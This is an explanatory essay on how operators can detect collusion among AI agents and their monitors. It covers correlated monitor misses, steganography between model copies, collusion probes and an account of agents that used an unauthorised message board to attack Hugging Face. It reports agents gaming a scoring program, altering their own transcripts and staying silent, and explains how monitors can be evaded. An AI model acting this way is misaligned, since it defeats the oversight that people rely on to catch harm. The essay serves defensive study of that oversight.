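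An operator can measure how often the monitor recognizes tests built from the shop's own cases, since Li and colleagues released their software for use with other tests. The planted edits should be compared with real edits that people have confirmed are harmful, because the monitor could tell planted edits from harmless ones just by detecting the harm. Another approach is to adjust a model's internal activity so that it behaves in a test as it does with real users. Researchers have done this with a model they trained to treat the two differently. It requires access to the model's internals, which an online shop renting a commercial model doesn't have.

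### How often three monitors all miss

Even honest monitors will sometimes all miss the same harmful action. If three monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, all three will miss 0.1% of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But language models' errors are correlated, and the average correlation for the three frontier judges described earlier was 0.56. If the correlation between each pair of monitors is 0.5, then under a standard model all three will miss about 3.9% of harmful actions, nearly 40 times as many.

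The beta-binomial model, as it is called, assumes that some harmful actions are harder to spot than others. Each action has its own miss probability, which comes from a beta distribution with parameters a and b, and the monitors err independently once that probability is fixed. The parameters follow from the miss rate and the correlation:

average miss rate = a ÷ (a + b) = 0.1

correlation between two monitors = 1 ÷ (a + b + 1) = 0.5

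These give a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. If k monitors have already missed an action, the chance that the next one also misses it is (a + k) ÷ (a + b + k). For the three monitors, this gives:

- first monitor: 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.10
- second monitor, if the first missed: 1.1 ÷ 2 = 0.55
- third monitor, if both missed: 2.1 ÷ 3 = 0.70

The chance that all three miss is 0.10 × 0.55 × 0.70 = 0.0385. The later probabilities are higher because an action that one monitor has missed is probably hard to detect.

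| Correlation | Two monitors both miss | Three all miss | Ten all miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | practically never |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.002% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

With a correlation of 0.5, ten monitors all miss the same problem more often than two independent monitors would. The exact figures depend on the statistical model, because the correlation between pairs doesn't fully determine how often three monitors miss together. For three monitors with these miss rates and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the chance that all three miss can be anywhere from 1% to 5.5%, which is at least ten times what it would be if they were independent.

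The operator should account for this correlation when harm comes to light later. In a month with 100 harmful actions, three honest monitors with this correlation would all miss the same four or so. Finding four unreported actions is therefore no evidence that the monitors agreed to keep quiet, although an operator who assumed their errors were independent would have expected only one every ten months.

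The operator can check the calculation by planting harmful edits. Of 300 planted edits, about 12 should get past all three monitors. If none do, the monitors' errors overlap less than the operator assumed, the planted edits are easier to catch than real ones, or the monitors recognised the test.

### Price screens for cartels

Competition authorities have long had to decide whether firms that behave alike have made an agreement. In bid-rigging, firms decide in advance who will win a contract, and the others submit deliberately high bids. Rigged bids often vary less than competitive ones. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues found that after one such conspiracy collapsed, the average price fell by 16% and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled. They then looked for areas around Louisville where petrol prices were unusually steady from 1996 to 2002 and found none.

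In *Screening for Bid-rigging*, Imhof, Karagök and Rutz (2017) applied a screen of this kind to 282 road-building contracts from one Swiss canton, with bids from 138 firms. They had no prior information about collusion. Two of the three worked for the Swiss Competition Commission.

They combined two measures. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of all the bids divided by their average, and a low value means the bids are close together. The relative distance is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids, and a high value means the winning bid is far below a tight group of losing bids. For example, bids of 100, 105, 106 and 107 have a coefficient of variation of about 0.03 and a relative distance of 5. They considered a contract suspicious if the first measure was 0.06 or lower and the second was above 1. They chose the 0.06 threshold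 based on cartels the commission had already uncovered.

The screen flagged 80 contracts, or 28%. Only 17 firms had bid on at least a tenth of the flagged contracts, and the researchers found the same 17 when they tightened the thresholds. They then examined which firms bid together, where they were active and whether they took turns winning. The commission opened an investigation in 2013 and sanctioned eight firms in 2016, although an appeal was pending when the paper appeared.

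The first pass had singled out about twice as many firms as the commission went on to sanction. Some of the others may also have been guilty, but the gap shows why the researchers wanted both measures to agree before they called a contract suspicious. A false positive could have led to a search of an honest firm. In South Korea, an automated system launched in 2006 gave so many tenders high scores that officials struggled to choose which to investigate, according to the OECD's *Data Screening Tools in Competition Investigations* (2022). The Korean authority finished improving the system in 2018, and 13 of the 16 cases in which it used the system to investigate and sanction firms up to 2021 came in that year or later. The OECD says that screens can justify an investigation but rarely provide sufficient proof.

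Thresholds set in one setting also often don't work well in another. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) found that normal levels of its main measures differed considerably between countries, while the relative change under collusion was similar. An operator should likewise compare monitors with their own past behaviour rather than with a threshold set elsewhere.

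Unnatural uniformity in a monitor could take the form of alarm counts that barely vary. If a monitor averages eight alarms a week, ten weeks in a row with seven, eight or nine alarms each would occur by chance about 0.01% of the time. The most likely explanation is innocent, such as a setting that limits the number of alarms to what reviewers can handle, but such a setting would also hide a rise in harm.

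### Matching answers in exams

Statistical tests for exam copying have to distinguish copying from mistakes that two people share because they learned from the same material. *Catching Cheating Students* (Levitt and Lin, 2015) examines a science course at a top American university after two students reported cheating. It presents strong evidence that at least 10% of students had copied and that studying together couldn't explain the matches. Matching wrong answers were a stronger sign of copying than matching right ones, for much the same reason operators should compare monitors on their misses.

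This method can also lead to false accusations. NBER's *How to Catch Cheating Students?* reports that 214 students took both the third midterm and the final, which makes 22,791 pairs. If a test wrongly flagged one innocent pair in 1,000, it would flag about 23 innocent pairs. The seating plan helps identify these false matches, because copying should occur between students who sit near each other.

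When the university assigned seats at random and increased monitoring, cheating virtually disappeared. The university made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. But random seating is a useful idea for AI monitors, because it removes the opportunity to copy without changing which students studied together.

### What carries over to AI monitors

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes AI versions of many of these methods. It recommends screening for suspiciously stable patterns, holding audits at random times so that agents can't predict them, and replaying past cases under changed conditions. It also suggests rotating the overseers and using models from different developers. The paper is conceptual and includes no new experiments.

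Idowu and colleagues suggest adapting leniency, the practice of sparing the first cartel member to confess, to AI agents. In the European truck cartel, the manufacturer MAN reported the others and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. The first AI agent to report a collusive pattern could also escape the penalty, and later reporters could receive smaller benefits, so each agent would have a reason to report before the others.

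I think leniency is the hardest of these methods to transfer to AI systems, and Idowu and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. An AI system may take part in a collusive pattern without any internal representation of it, so it would have nothing to confess. Human informants can hand over emails and documents, but an AI system's account of its own conduct is difficult to verify, and systems might file false reports to collect the reward. The threat of punishment also deters less when a developer can copy, reset or slightly modify the system. A monitor unaffected by rewards and penalties would have no reason to come forward.

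A lack of confessions is ambiguous even among firms. Leniency applications in OECD jurisdictions fell by 58% between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). That could mean there were fewer cartels or fewer cartel members willing to confess. Applications later rose to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016 (OECD, 2025).

Screens and audits don't depend on a monitor reporting its own misconduct, but they have trouble telling coordination from correlation. Idowu and colleagues call this the fundamental challenge in monitoring AI systems for collusion, because models with similar training will behave alike without any agreement. The Swiss researchers could take their thresholds from cartels with known members, but nobody has a comparable record of colluding AI monitors. For many new uses of AI, nobody knows what normal behaviour looks like either.

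To help find out why monitors miss the same planted cases, the operator can run them in isolation, with no shared memory and no access to each other's output, and pair them with agents at random. If they then have fewer misses in common, they were probably influencing each other, although one may only have been deferring to another's verdict. If the overlap stays the same, shared training is the more likely cause, but copies of one model would also produce that result if each decided to protect the agent without communicating.

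## Looking for hidden signals between copies of a model

An operator can isolate monitors from each other, but a monitor still has to read what the agent writes. If the agent and monitor are copies of one model, the agent's comments could in principle carry a message that the monitor understands and a human auditor doesn't. The copies may also coordinate without any message. The evidence that could reveal coordination is different in each case.

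### Three kinds of coordination

| Kind | How it might look at the shop | Evidence that could reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open but unauthorised channel | The agent and the monitor leave each other plain notes in a folder that nobody meant them to share | Records of file access and network traffic, then the notes themselves |
| Hidden message in ordinary-looking text | A comment about page speed tells the monitor to clear the edit | Rewording the comment changes the monitor's verdict but not that of an equally capable outsider |
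| No message | The monitor clears the edit because it expects that a copy of itself would do the same | Harm still gets through after the operator cuts every link, and the verdict depends on who seems to have written the edit |

Communication over an open channel is the easiest to prove once somebody finds the channel. The agents in the Hugging Face incident used an unauthorised message board that anyone with access could read. Simple tools may be enough to detect collusion in such text. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tried two detectors on conversations in which agents had colluded openly without being told to. A classifier that only counts words scored 0.89, while a detector that reads the models' internal activity scored 0.50, the same as guessing. The hard part for the operator is finding the channel, because a monitor that reads only the approved channel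 will miss messages sent elsewhere.

A hidden message is harder to prove because the operator can have the whole text and still not know that it contains one. If the copies coordinate without a message, the operator has nothing to intercept and can detect the coordination only from their behaviour.

### A warden reading the prisoners' letters

In 1983 Gustavus Simmons described the prisoners' problem. Two prisoners in separate cells are allowed to write to each other as long as the warden can read every letter. To plan an escape, they need to hide their messages in letters that look innocent.

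Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, turned the warden's task into a statistical test. The warden knows how likely each possible letter is when the prisoners are just writing to each other, and how likely it is when they are hiding something. He sees a letter and has to decide which of the two produced it. Relative entropy measures how different the two sets of probabilities are:

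D = sum over all letters of P(letter if ordinary) × log₂[P(letter if ordinary) ÷ P(letter if message-bearing)]

D is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Cachin showed that a warden who never accuses an innocent prisoner must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^−D.

Suppose three-quarters of message-bearing letters contain some oddity that never occurs in ordinary ones, and the rest look exactly like ordinary letters. Each ordinary-looking letter is four times as likely when the prisoners are hiding nothing, so D is log₂ 4, or 2. The warden must miss at least 2^−2, or 25%, of the hidden messages, and he achieves that minimum by flagging every letter with the oddity and no others. Accepting some false accusations barely helps, since by Cachin's more general formula a warden who wrongly accuses 1% of innocent letters must still miss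 about 23%. If D were 0.1, a warden who made no false accusations would miss at least 93%.

Reading more letters can help because their relative entropies add up if the letters are independent and the prisoners hide something in all of them or in none. At 0.1 per letter, 100 letters total 10, and the lowest possible miss rate falls to about 0.1%. An operator looking for hidden signals should therefore test a month of an agent's comments together. This works much less well if the agent hides a message in only one comment among thousands.

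If D is zero, the warden can't detect hidden messages by reading more letters. Suppose the warden puts the chance of a hidden message at 1%. In the example where D is 2, a clean-looking letter lowers that chance to about 0.25%. When D is zero, a clean-looking letter is equally likely with or without a message, so the chance stays at 1% even after a thousand letters. Clean-looking text therefore can't prove that no signal exists. It isn't evidence of a signal either, and an operator who treated it as suspicious would have to suspect every model.

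Cachin warned that the model is only as good as its description of real messages. A message encoded as random characters would count as perfectly hidden if prisoners' ordinary letters were random too, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random characters.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* why this is a serious problem for language models. To describe ordinary text, an operator would need samples known to contain no hidden messages, but the operator doesn't yet have a way to tell which samples those are. Normal reasoning also varies a lot between models and training methods, so samples from one model may not suit another.

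Researchers often ask an AI judge whether a text looks strange. But hidden content can look normal, and training can make a model write strangely for no purpose. Anwar and colleagues cite oddly worded reasoning from OpenAI's o3, which could be an attempt at encoding or a harmless quirk. They also cite evidence that current models can reason in simple codes when instructed to, but do worse as the text becomes more complex.

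### Rewording the message and watching the receiver

A wartime story about telegrams suggests a better test. A censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The change meant nothing to an ordinary reader, so the reply suggested that the exact words mattered to the recipient.

Anwar and colleagues build a formal measure on the same idea, that a hidden message is only useful if it affects what the receiver does. They compare the receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Their measure, the steganographic gap, is how much the message helps the receiver minus how much it helps the sentinel.

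Suppose an agent's notes contain hidden hints for passing software tests. The receiver passes 60% of the tests without the notes and 85% with them, while the sentinel's pass rate rises from 60% to 65%. The gap between their improvements is 25 − 5 = 20 percentage points. Dividing this by the receiver's 25-point improvement gives 0.8, so four-fifths of the useful information was available only to the receiver. In the researchers' controlled experiments, the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the monitor's ability.

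If the agent used a hidden message to get a monitor to approve harmful edits, the monitor's verdicts would get worse, so the shop's operator should measure changes in the verdicts rather than gains in accuracy. The operator can take the 50 edits that people confirmed as harmful and have a weak trusted model reword the agent's comments without changing the code. The strong monitor then judges each edit twice, once with the original comments and once with the reworded ones. The original comments must be the agent's own, because comments the operator wrote for a planted edit would carry no message from the agent.

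Suppose the monitor clears 20 of the edits when they carry the original comments and only six when the comments are reworded. After rerunning the originals to check for noise, the operator should give both versions to a similarly capable model from another developer. If that model also clears fewer reworded edits, the rewording probably removed a reassuring detail that would have persuaded any reader. If only the monitor changes its verdicts, the cause is specific to the copies, but it might not be a message, because AI judges' preference for models similar to themselves could produce the same result.

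In the best-known published test of rewording, Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) examined whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet hid useful information in the wording of its reasoning. Researchers had another model reword the reasoning on maths problems, then trained a model on the reworded text. Performance was no worse than after training on the originals, so the exact wording probably carried little of the reasoning. Rewording the text in separate chunks, which made its style less consistent, gave slightly worse results.

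However, the experiment tested reasoning that a model writes for its own use, not messages to another model. A signal that affected only whether a monitor cleared an edit might not change a maths score. Anwar and colleagues also point out that this approach can't detect signals that survive rewording. If the shop's monitor gives the same verdicts on both versions, the operator can rule out only signals that depend on the exact words and affect those verdicts.

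### Traits that pass between models during training

Models can pass traits to each other through data that seems unrelated to those traits. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment, in which researchers tell a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They then train a student model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, and it may start answering with cat puns.

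The student changes because training on the numbers adjusts its parameters. It isn't following an instruction hidden in the numbers, and the teacher doesn't need to intend the change. Two copies already at work in the shop have fixed parameters, so they can't pass a trait to each other this way by reading each other's comments.

The effect appears reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also found it in smaller open models from Alibaba and Google. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that traits have passed through code and written reasoning as well as numbers. In the number experiments, the trait was still transmitted after a filter for the correct format removed 23% to 38% of the data.

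Teacher and student don't seem to need the same underlying model as a starting point, at least when the models are small, although researchers first thought they did. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) tested models from the Pythia family, which let researchers vary one part of training at a time. Traits passed between models that started from different parameter values, saw their training data in a different order, or differed in both ways. Traits also passed in both directions between a model with 160 million parameters and one with 410 million, which can't have started from the same values. All these models belonged to one family, so the result doesn't show that a trait would pass just as easily between models from different developers.

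Nobody has settled why the effect occurs. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Other proposals attribute it to statistical links between particular words, or to patterns across whole sequences. The effect can also be broader than the original experiments suggested. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student may pick up clusters of traits related to the teacher's, so testing only for the teacher's trait can miss a change.

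An operator should therefore find out which models produced a monitor's training data. Suppose a developer trains the shop's monitor on text from the agent it will watch, after removing everything about security or oversight. The monitor could still pick up some of the agent's tendencies, which would make the two more likely to reach the same verdict without communicating. The published experiments mostly used simple preferences such as favourite animals, so it is plausible that this could lead to peer leniency, but it hasn't been demonstrated.

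### Higher prices with no message

Markets offer a way to study coordination without messages, because economists can calculate how independent firms would behave. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) had two AI agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Both agents were the same small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, but could not message the other.

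Each unit cost $1 to produce. Two perfectly competitive firms would charge about $1.47, and two firms acting as a monopoly would charge about $1.93. The researchers measured collusion by profit:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The competitive profit was 22.30 per firm and the monopoly profit was 33.75. Agents told only to maximise profit averaged 27.36, a profit gain of 5.06 ÷ 11.45, or 0.44. Their profits were nearly halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, with no agreement and no instruction to collude. Telling this model to avoid collusion lowered profits but raised the average price to $1.90, apparently because the longer instructions made its decisions less rational. The same instructions worked better with GPT-5.4.

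The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity, pushing it towards competition or collusion without changing its instructions. The profit gain ranged from 0.013 at one extreme to 0.781 at the other. An AI judge read the agents' reasoning at each setting, but its estimate of the probability that they were colluding stayed between 32% and 34%. Seven different AI judges also failed to track the change, whether they gave a probability or a score from 1 to 10.

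Collusion can therefore increase greatly with no visible change in the stated reasoning. The researchers think the written reasoning was never a reliable guide to how the model set its prices, and they don't conclude that the agents were hiding their intentions. Stated reasoning may still be somewhat informative, since an explicit instruction to collude did change what the agents wrote. The largest gap between collusion and stated reasoning also came from altering one small model's internals, and the gap may be smaller in models in ordinary use.

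Critics could also object that high prices without an agreement are sensible business. Firms can legally follow each other's prices, and a simulated market leaves out much of what makes coordination hard. The researchers reply that the law tolerates such behaviour because people find it hard to sustain, and AI agents may not. They want agents to pass tests of how they actually set prices before firms can use them in markets.

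The practical lesson for monitors is to measure outcomes. An economist can calculate a competitive price, but the shop's operator can't calculate how often monitors would stay silent if they weren't colluding. The operator can still compare their verdicts on cases of confirmed harm. If those verdicts get worse while the written explanations stay the same, the explanations shouldn't reassure anyone.

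### What collusion detectors respond to

If neither text nor stated reasoning is reliable, an operator might examine the models' internal activations with probes, like those in OpenAI's first layer of monitoring. One published probe, from a benchmark called NARCBench, separated colluding groups from honest ones with scores close to 1. But in these earlier tests, every colluding agent had been instructed to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction, whether or not the agent followed it.

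Mohsin and Rahman designed a study to tell these possibilities apart. Groups of three to eight agents, all copies of the open model Qwen3-14B, discussed a case in public for four rounds and then voted between two options. The evidence supported one option. From the first, second or third round, each colluder had a private instruction to push the other option without being noticed. When there were several colluders, they also shared a private channel. The monitor had access to the public messages and each agent's internal activity, but not to the instructions or the private channel.

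The study's main improvement was to include honest groups that resemble colluding ones:

| Group | What selected agents received | Number of groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colluders | An instruction to push the worse option secretly | 1,000 |
| Honest coordinators | A private channel and an honest reason to use it | 600 |
| Refusers | The colluders' instruction, plus a note that they had decided not to follow it | 300 |
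| Open advocates | A preference for the worse option that they could state openly | 150 |
| Groups under cost pressure | Nothing private, but the chair publicly favoured the worse option | 150 |
| Ordinary groups | Nothing | 700 |

The last five rows total 1,900 groups that shouldn't set off an alarm. Mohsin and Rahman mostly set each detector's threshold so that 19 of them (1%) did, then counted how many of the 1,000 attempts the detector caught. They also ran 1,476 discussions in which agents reviewed code changes with hidden flaws, such as a missing access check.

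One pitfall in earlier tests was scoring a discussion after the vote. A successful attempt by definition contains votes for the worse option, so a rule that looks for such votes scored 0.990 after the vote but caught nothing before it. AI judges that read the conversation scored 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. A detector that recognises collusion only from the result is little use to an operator who wants to stop the harm, and it will miss attempts that fail.

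Another pitfall was detecting the instruction to collude rather than the decision to do so. The NARCBench probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, which is no better than chance. Mohsin and Rahman also rebuilt a second published detector, AcMAS, which looks for agents whose internal activity differs from normal. It flagged 88% of colluders, but also 85% of refusers and 76% of honest coordinators.

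They then trained a better probe on data that included refusers and the other honest groups. It caught 86% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate, and 70% at 0.1%. But when they removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed, the probe's score at telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. Two other models and the code-review task showed smaller drops, to between 0.75 and 0.80. The probe also flagged 59% of the groups whose colluders had received the instruction but never acted on it. Removing the instruction gives the probe unfamiliar input, which could explain part of the fall, but the 59% result doesn't depend on removing anything.

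The remaining pitfall was to assume that a probe is better than a text monitor at interpreting evidence when it merely has access to more information. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. The strongest text monitor the researchers could build from each agent's public arguments caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Most of the evidence wasn't in the public conversation, so a better text monitor couldn't have closed much of the gap with the probe.

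| Detector, scored before the vote | Catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- |
| Rule that looks for votes | 0% |
| Published NARCBench probe | 7% |
| Best AI judge reading the conversation | 25% |
| Probe trained with refusers and other honest groups | 86% |
| Probe trained on agents' own choices | 45% |

The last row comes from an attempt to detect the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction and let each choose whether to join, then trained a probe to separate those who joined from those who refused. Since every agent had the instruction, the probe couldn't use it to tell them apart. Without that cue, it still scored 0.73, so the models' internal activity contains some trace of the decision. Its worst false alarms came from honest coordinators, and more training examples didn't improve it.

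Where collusion is rare, nearly all of this probe's flags would be false alarms, as they are for the shop's other monitors.

The researchers also trained a collusive goal into some agents' parameters, so no text mentioned it. Both probes ranked these agents above honest ones, with scores of at least 0.92, but the thresholds transferred badly. The probe trained with refusers flagged every group with the implanted goal, but also 21% to 28% of the honest comparison groups. The probe trained on choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups with the goal. This test covered just ten scenarios, and the probes may have detected some other trace of the extra training.

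Nearly all the collusion in the study began with an instruction or with training on instructed examples, so it is still unclear whether probes can detect collusion that models develop by themselves. The models were fairly small, one person wrote all the scenarios, and nobody trained the agents to defeat the probes. An online shop that rents a commercial model would also have to rely on the model's developer to run the probes.

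A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful when the operator can't see what an agent was told, for example after an outsider slips an instruction into a file that the agent reads. Mohsin and Rahman's live version caught 93% of attempts, usually in the round when the instruction arrived, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. After an alarm, the operator should check what the agent received and whether it acted on it, because an agent that refused may also set off the alarm.

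## Investigating a suspected case when the investigator is also an AI

After an alarm, investigators have to find out what the agents did. A large incident leaves more records than people can read, so the investigators need AI models to read for them, perhaps including the model under suspicion. This happened after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026.

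Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the attack for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model.

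The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and some of its tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. When agents couldn't solve their task honestly, they looked for ways to fool the scoring program, and most of those that joined the attack hoped to learn how that program worked.

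The agents worked together to defeat a check, which fits the definition of collusion. But the check was a scoring program, and neither OpenAI nor the outside investigators describe an AI monitor that kept quiet to protect the agents.

### What first alerted people

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits its own AI-assisted detection with first noticing the attack.

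| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents went on using the board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to the hacking test and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
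| July 5 | A monitoring alert followed an outage that the agents' heavy activity had caused | OpenAI took the affected service offline, blocked the weakness it had found and resumed testing on July 7 |
| By July 13 | Hugging Face's detection system flagged the attack | Hugging Face cut off the agents and disclosed the attack on July 16 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

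OpenAI's tools raised two alarms before the attack began, so the incident is not a clear example of joint silence. The first alarm led responders to a message board, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't realize at the time that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's account that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

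OpenAI describes no alerts in the two weeks after July 5, a quiet period that followed the repair. The whole attack on Hugging Face took place in those two weeks. An operator who has just fixed a weakness expects the alarms to stop, and so can easily take silence as proof that the repair worked. In this case the agents had found a different weakness. After any repair, an operator should plant a case of the same misbehaviour in a different form to check that the monitors would still notice it.

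The July 19 alarm concerned separate activity in OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI at first had no sign that the activity was related to Hugging Face. Its responders then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. Without Hugging Face's records, OpenAI would probably have taken longer to make the connection.

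### Monitors that weren't reading

OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but mostly on internal coding work and not on research workloads such as this test. It had also switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the reviewing model that checks risky actions in OpenAI's coding product. This left most of the monitoring to general security tools.

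As far as anyone has established, no strong monitor read the attack and cleared it. The monitors were silent because those best placed to understand the agents' activity weren't reading it. To interpret a week of silence, an operator needs to know what share of that week's activity each monitor read.

OpenAI has tested some of its newer safeguards on records of the incident. It says its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that in preliminary tests its reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. These claims are plausible, since the agents' reasoning often described openly what they were doing. But OpenAI made them after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate. The outside investigators were not assigned to check them. An earlier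 alarm might not have stopped the attack, because the June 27 alarm reached staff two weeks before the breach and did not prevent it.

### Silence among the agents

The agents were the best-informed witnesses, but none of them alerted a person. Wijk and colleagues had Sol search all of their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that warned someone or thought about doing so. Sol found ten possible cases. Three to six were genuine, and in each of those the agent considered giving a warning but decided against it. Some agents thought that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and didn't look for one. A few took their concerns to the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

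If the agents had decided independently, the rule of three would put each one's chance of warning a person below about 0.25%. But nearly all were copies of one model, and they had read each other's messages, so their silence was closer to one decision repeated many times.

Drexler argues that a single honest system can expose the others. In this case, none of the 1,200 potential informants reported anything. But Drexler was writing about systems that differ from each other, and these agents had no obvious way to report. The case is better evidence against relying on copies of a model to report each other than against his argument as a whole.

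Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. Nobody has established why the rest, at most about 50, didn't join. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Other agents held back only from particular steps. One thought it would be manipulative to email the owner of a private dataset and persuaded another agent not to, but it probably still took part in the attack. More agents may have refused, since the investigators ran some of their searches on only 10 to 30 transcripts. They still conclude that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did.

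The reason for the agents' silence is still unclear. Many wrote about helping their "peers" or the "collective", which resembles the protectiveness in the leniency experiments. But when Sol sorted the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, it classified 97 as interested in the scoring program and 21 as wanting to help peers or the group. Most agents therefore had a reason to join other than loyalty. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes this habit spread to unofficial channels.

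An experiment could distinguish between some of these causes. If the same agents reported the misconduct once they had a clearly labelled way to reach a person, the lack of one was probably the main problem. If they still kept quiet, and also kept quiet about misconduct that didn't help them pass the test, loyalty or indifference would be more likely. Outsiders can't run this experiment on the model that led the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

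### An analyst that shares a suspect's model

Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Even if each transcript had only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. They gave most of the reading to Sol, which used large groups of agents for the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages, far more than three people could check.

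Other instances of Sol had taken part in the attack. The instances that analysed it had no memory of this, but they had the same training and so probably the same tendencies.

They made plenty of ordinary mistakes. One omitted a large amount of data from a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. In an open-ended search for anything interesting, many of Sol's claims did not hold up when checked. The wording of a search could also change its result considerably. One search found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria put the figure at around 50%. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

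Sol's charitable readings are harder to dismiss. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as something harmless. The Sol analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second Sol analyst to review it, that analyst suggested the first may have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change. Those agents were also attackers, so their approval didn't excuse it, but Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about.

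That has the same effect as peer leniency, though the cause may have nothing to do with sympathy for AI systems. A model that reads a very long account from one point of view may adopt its assumptions, whoever the narrator is. Giving Sol the same episode with a human intruder in place of the agent would help show whether it favours AI systems or reads uncritically.

Wijk and colleagues also say they can't rule out that Sol lied or deliberately misled them. Sol had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and reading about that cooperation might have made Sol more likely to collude with the agents. They noticed no specific lies and have no specific evidence that either analyst deliberately played down the harmful change, but they aren't confident they would have caught a lie.

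The known errors look more like unreliability than a plan to deceive. Inventing a difference between two datasets protects nobody, and a chart with missing data protects someone only if the missing data is incriminating. This is only weak evidence against deception, because a careful liar would also make ordinary mistakes.

Leniency would make Sol understate misconduct, so it is unlikely to have produced the findings that about 700 agents joined the attack and that none warned a person. A lenient analyst would have wanted to mention a warning. Leniency is more likely to have distorted the reassuring findings, especially the finding that agents seldom tried to hide their actions from people. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and their own unfinished search for severe deception had found nothing notable by the time of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues suspect that Sol also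 exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, so claims about their sophistication may be too strong.

### When agents have altered the evidence

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that misrepresented what an agent had done or the result. The agents did this because they mistakenly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. All the altered entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and there was no sign that agents had used them to hide anything important.

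The true number is probably higher than 96. Sol's first search for deception missed the alterations entirely, and the later search designed to find them missed several known cases. Wijk and colleagues still think that large, well-hidden alterations are unlikely, because they would expect to see cases of intermediate severity too. The argument is reasonable, but it assumes that agents would have progressed gradually and left the intermediate attempts visible. Many agents tried to change older entries, but the investigators found no case in which one succeeded. The investigators couldn't examine what happened after July 13, when the agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems.

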